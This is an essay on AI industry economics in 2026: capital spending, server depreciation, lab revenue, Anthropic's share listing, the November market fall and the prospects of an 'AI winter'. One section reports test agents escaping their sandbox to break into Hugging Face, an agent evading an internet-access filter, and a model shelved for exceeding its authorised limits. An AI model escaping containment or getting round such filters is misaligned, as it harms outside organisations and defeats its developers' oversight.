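Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do most of the building. Their capital spending, which covers long-lasting assets such as data centres and servers, was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). They forecast $720–740 billion for the whole year, and Amazon and Alphabet said they would spend considerably more in 2027. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre owners could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses would generate in cash (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026).

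Until recently these companies could pay for AI from their profits. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. They and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

The older businesses that fund this spending have also begun to weaken. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that sales at Amazon's online stores grew by just 2% in the third quarter, and that Alphabet's advertising sales grew at their slowest pace in five quarters. Google's chief business officer admitted that searches in its AI Mode earn less from advertisements than ordinary ones, so AI was competing with the business that pays for it. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value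 the next day.

Shortages of data centres, electricity and memory chips could also slow the growth in computation, and so the progress of the models. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. The largest operational AI data centre, Colossus 2, draws nearly as much power as a big nuclear reactor produces. Local grids often can't supply that much for years, so some companies install their own generators. Memory chips have been scarce since late 2025, when manufacturers moved production towards the kind that AI processors need. These shortages are the opposite of what investors found in 2001, when most of the new fibre lay unused.

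### One year's spending against the laboratories' revenue

A server bought in 2026 will bring in revenue for several years, so comparing $730 billion of spending, the middle of the forecast, with a single year's revenue is misleading. A fairer comparison spreads the cost over the life of the equipment.

Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's figures for the third quarter. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and network equipment, which have a useful life of about six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. Suppose all four companies divide their spending this way and their data centres last 20 years on average.

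- Servers and network equipment: 65% of $730 billion is $474.5 billion, or $79 billion a year over six years.
- Data centres: 35% of $730 billion is $255.5 billion, or $13 billion a year over 20 years.

The equipment bought in 2026 would then cost about $92 billion a year. In September, according to Todd, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. The two largest independent laboratories therefore had combined annualised revenue of about $135 billion.

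| Assumed life of servers | Yearly cost of the 2026 spending | As a share of lab revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years | $92 billion | 68% |
| 4 years | $131 billion | 97% |
| 3 years | $171 billion | 127% |

The answer depends heavily on how long the servers stay useful. A chip may run for six years, but customers may not want to rent it for that long if much better ones come out every year. The current generation of chips is too new for anyone to have seen how long they stay useful.

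This calculation covers only one year's equipment. If the four companies spent $730 billion every year, the yearly cost would rise to about $550 billion by the sixth year, even with the longest server life in the table. The laboratories also can't pay all their revenue to the equipment's owners. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, and at that rate the two laboratories would pass on only about $74 billion. The table also leaves out the costs of electricity, staff and interest.

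Other omitted facts favour the companies. They use much of the equipment themselves, and they rent it to thousands of customers besides OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's cloud business had third-quarter revenue of $30.7 billion, more than double that of a year before, and an operating profit of $11.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). But not all of this revenue comes from AI, and some of it is the laboratories' own spending, which should not be counted twice.

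Revenue at its late-2026 level could just about support one year's equipment purchases, but not six years of buying at the same rate. The companies are betting that revenue will grow several times over before the costs accumulate.

### Revenue, prices and customers

For most of the boom, outsiders had only the annualised figures that laboratories announced or leaked. A company usually calculates these by multiplying a recent month's figure by twelve, and no auditor checks them. Better information came on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. A company is legally liable for false statements in such an application, although any figures it gives for part of a year are normally unaudited.

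According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its net loss for that half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge. Investors held notes that they could exchange for shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The operating loss, the gap between revenue and the cost of running the business, was $693 million. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) adds that Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June.

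How much existing customers spend may be the most relevant figure for judging whether a winter is coming. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers who had spent $100 a year earlier now spent about $900 on average, counting those who had left. In the late 1980s, by contrast, businesses were giving up expert systems.

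This is the record of one unusually successful company, and much of its growth came from a single use, writing software. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter, though he thinks it probably picked up in the fourth (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Anthropic has also promised to spend up to $807 billion on computing over about ten years, by *The New York Times*' count. Some of these agreements are conditional, but honouring them all would cost an average of $81 billion a year, more than the company's annualised revenue in September.

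Critics suspect that part of the demand is circular. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so some of their money comes back to them as revenue. Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American housing before 2008, has bet against Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and argues that its customers are nearly all "funded by their dealers". Such deals make the boom fragile, because trouble at one company quickly spreads to its partners. But the deals don't account for the 12,000 organisations that each spend at least $100,000 a year on Anthropic's models.

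Falling prices are another argument against the pessimists. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of one set of Chollet's original puzzles, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. Little more than a year later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for 52 cents each. These puzzles are an extreme case, but Epoch found in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. Something too expensive to be useful may therefore become cheap within a year or two, which weakens Ord's point about the cost of long thinking. Meta, for example, says its AI assistant Muse is very expensive to run but expects to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year. Cheaper AI also has a drawback for investors, because a laboratory can charge a high price only while its model is better than the alternatives, so it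 has to keep paying for new ones.

Companies that buy AI have gained less from it than companies that sell it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, yet the share of firms reporting any effect on profit had stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that 22% of American firms used AI, up four percentage points in eight months. An MIT report made the more dramatic claim that 95% of organisations get no return, but it dates from 2025, before agents became reliable enough for much programming work. The 37% figure can't stay flat for many years if AI is to earn what its builders need, though it doesn't mean that customers are giving up.

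### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

AI shares began to slide soon after the record of 6 October and fell much faster in the second half of November. By 25 November an index of chip makers was 43% below its June peak. The worst affected were neoclouds, young companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. Bonds issued by the largest, CoreWeave, had become so cheap that a buyer would earn almost 18% a year if the company paid its debts, a sign that investors thought it might not. Anthropic had begun trading the week before, and its shares briefly fell 11% below the $83 at which they were first sold.

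Explanations for the losses hardly mentioned fear of a technical plateau. CNA cites debt, rising costs, inflation, new tariffs and Democratic victories in the midterm elections, which made regulation of AI more likely. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) adds a leadership crisis at Nvidia and worries about circular financing. By 1 December much of the loss had reversed. Anthropic's shares had reached $110.76, and the S&P 500 was up about 8% for the year, though Nvidia was still about 34% below its peak. The recovery slowed the next day, according to trend's *US-Börsen schließen uneinheitlich* (2026).

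A partial recovery within a week does little to rule out a further fall. Fraza's *Пол Кругман попередив про ризик рецесії у США через ІІ-бульбашку* (2026), an account of the economist Paul Krugman's recent essays, reports his warning that the dot-com crash also paused before a deeper fall. He considers a recession almost inevitable if the bubble bursts, and estimates that American shares could lose $25 trillion if they returned to their 2019 value relative to the economy. He questions whether companies can earn enough from AI, not what the technology can do.

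The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had already warned in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp correction had increased and that AI companies' share prices looked particularly stretched. Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2021 to 2025, now expects the bubble to burst and cause a recession before the 2028 presidential election, with the neoclouds among the first to fail. He thinks technology companies have borrowed too much too quickly. Vašík answers that many leading dot-com companies had no proper revenue, while the biggest investors in AI have real profits and cash. That is a good reason to expect Alphabet or Microsoft to survive a crash, but the neoclouds have no such protection.

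### The chain of 1984, link by link

Later histories credit Schank and McDermott with describing a chain of events in which researchers lose faith, the press follows them, funders make cuts, and serious research ends.

Researchers have doubts about scaling, but they have not become pessimistic about the field. In AI Impacts' surveys, their forecasts for when machines will reach human level have moved earlier since 2022. The researchers who most want to slow AI development mostly fear that it will succeed.

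The press has become gloomy about AI as an investment independently of researchers. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, describes a study in which economists at Cambridge and London Business School used language models to score some 796,000 articles from 170 years of *The Economist* for signs of speculation. Based on the intensity of the warnings, they calculated a 97% probability that AI was in a bubble in September 2026, compared with 94% before the dot-com crash. The figure is less certain than it sounds, because there have been few large bubbles to calibrate such a method on, and the economists found that financial journalists often warn of crises that don't come. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares in November despite the warnings.

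The link between investors and research is stronger. In the 1970s a few officials at ARPA and one British research council paid for most of the famous laboratories' work, and a single decision could close a programme. Frontier research now depends on technology companies' profits and on lenders, shareholders and paying customers. No one person can cut off all this money, but most of these funders watch the same markets and can lose confidence together. On the day of the worst falls, shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, dropped 14% in Tokyo because people feared that OpenAI would find it harder to raise money.

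A long slump would affect some laboratories more than others. Google and Microsoft could fund research with income from their other businesses, as long as their shareholders allowed it. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and its business was close to breaking even. OpenAI is more vulnerable because it needs outside money for its plans and has postponed its own sale of shares until 2027.

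The last step in the argument, that cuts would end serious research, looks the weakest. If neoclouds went bankrupt, their creditors would sell or rent out the servers cheaply, much as creditors did with fibre after 2001. University researchers, who complain that they can't afford enough computation, might even benefit for a few years, though graduates hoping for jobs at frontier laboratories would not.

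A more serious threat is that business customers will be disappointed, as Schank feared, and decide that AI is not worth its cost. In late 2026, however, their spending was still rising fast, so a collapse of all research funding seems unlikely in the near future, even if share prices fall much further. A sharp cut in spending on data centres is easier to imagine, because the companies' debts are growing and they need much more revenue to justify their plans.

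### Companies that stopped their own work

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, and it held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during tests, and in August the company stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused the riskier parts of its own reinforcement learning for several weeks.

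On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got round a filter meant to limit its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic disclosed in its application to sell shares that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

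These pauses were precautions and are poor evidence of a winter. The developers stopped because their systems did things nobody had asked for, not because AI had fallen short of their promises, and investors were still eager to pay. Most of the pauses were also short and covered only part of the work. METR and other outsiders investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and a company about to seek investors had little reason to invent it, so safety was probably not an excuse for a disappointing model.

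The pauses could still contribute to a downturn. A model that ignores its limits is both unsafe and unreliable, and Marcus predicted in 2022 that investment would dry up if unreliability persisted. Idle equipment loses value whatever the reason for the pause. Longer, compulsory pauses would hurt companies that have borrowed on the assumption of rapid growth, and some investors sold their shares for this reason after the midterm elections. Anthropic has made clear that it will not slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads its filing as a plan to have AI improve AI so that it does not lose to its rivals. A long slowdown would therefore probably need a law or an agreement among the companies.

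### Evidence that would favour each side

The table lists several measures that could show within a year or two which side is closer to the truth. The first row concerns whether progress is reaching a plateau, and the others concern whether funding for the boom will last.

| What to watch | Late 2026 | Would favour a downturn | Would favour a continued boom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on Epoch's index | Rising 14–16 points a year | Under 8 points a year, the rate before April 2024 | At least the present rate, without a matching rise in cost per answer |
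| Spending by Anthropic's existing customers | About nine times that of a year earlier | Less than they spent the year before | Further growth while prices fall |
| Firms reporting any effect of AI on profit | 37%, unchanged in a year | No rise by 2028 | A clear rise, especially outside software |
| Useful life of servers | Six years in Alphabet's accounts | Companies shorten it or write off old chips | Customers still rent chips that are five years old |
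| Capital spending in 2027 | Forecasts above $1,000 billion | A cut because data centres stand idle | Growth limited only by power and chips |

The reason for a decline matters as much as its size. Spending could fall because a town cannot supply enough electricity or a government orders a pause, even if customers have not lost interest. Slower progress in capabilities would also be ambiguous if laboratories had stopped training their largest models for safety reasons. The clearest sign of a winter would be cuts to research at companies that could still afford it, together with fewer students choosing the field and fewer grants for researchers already in it.
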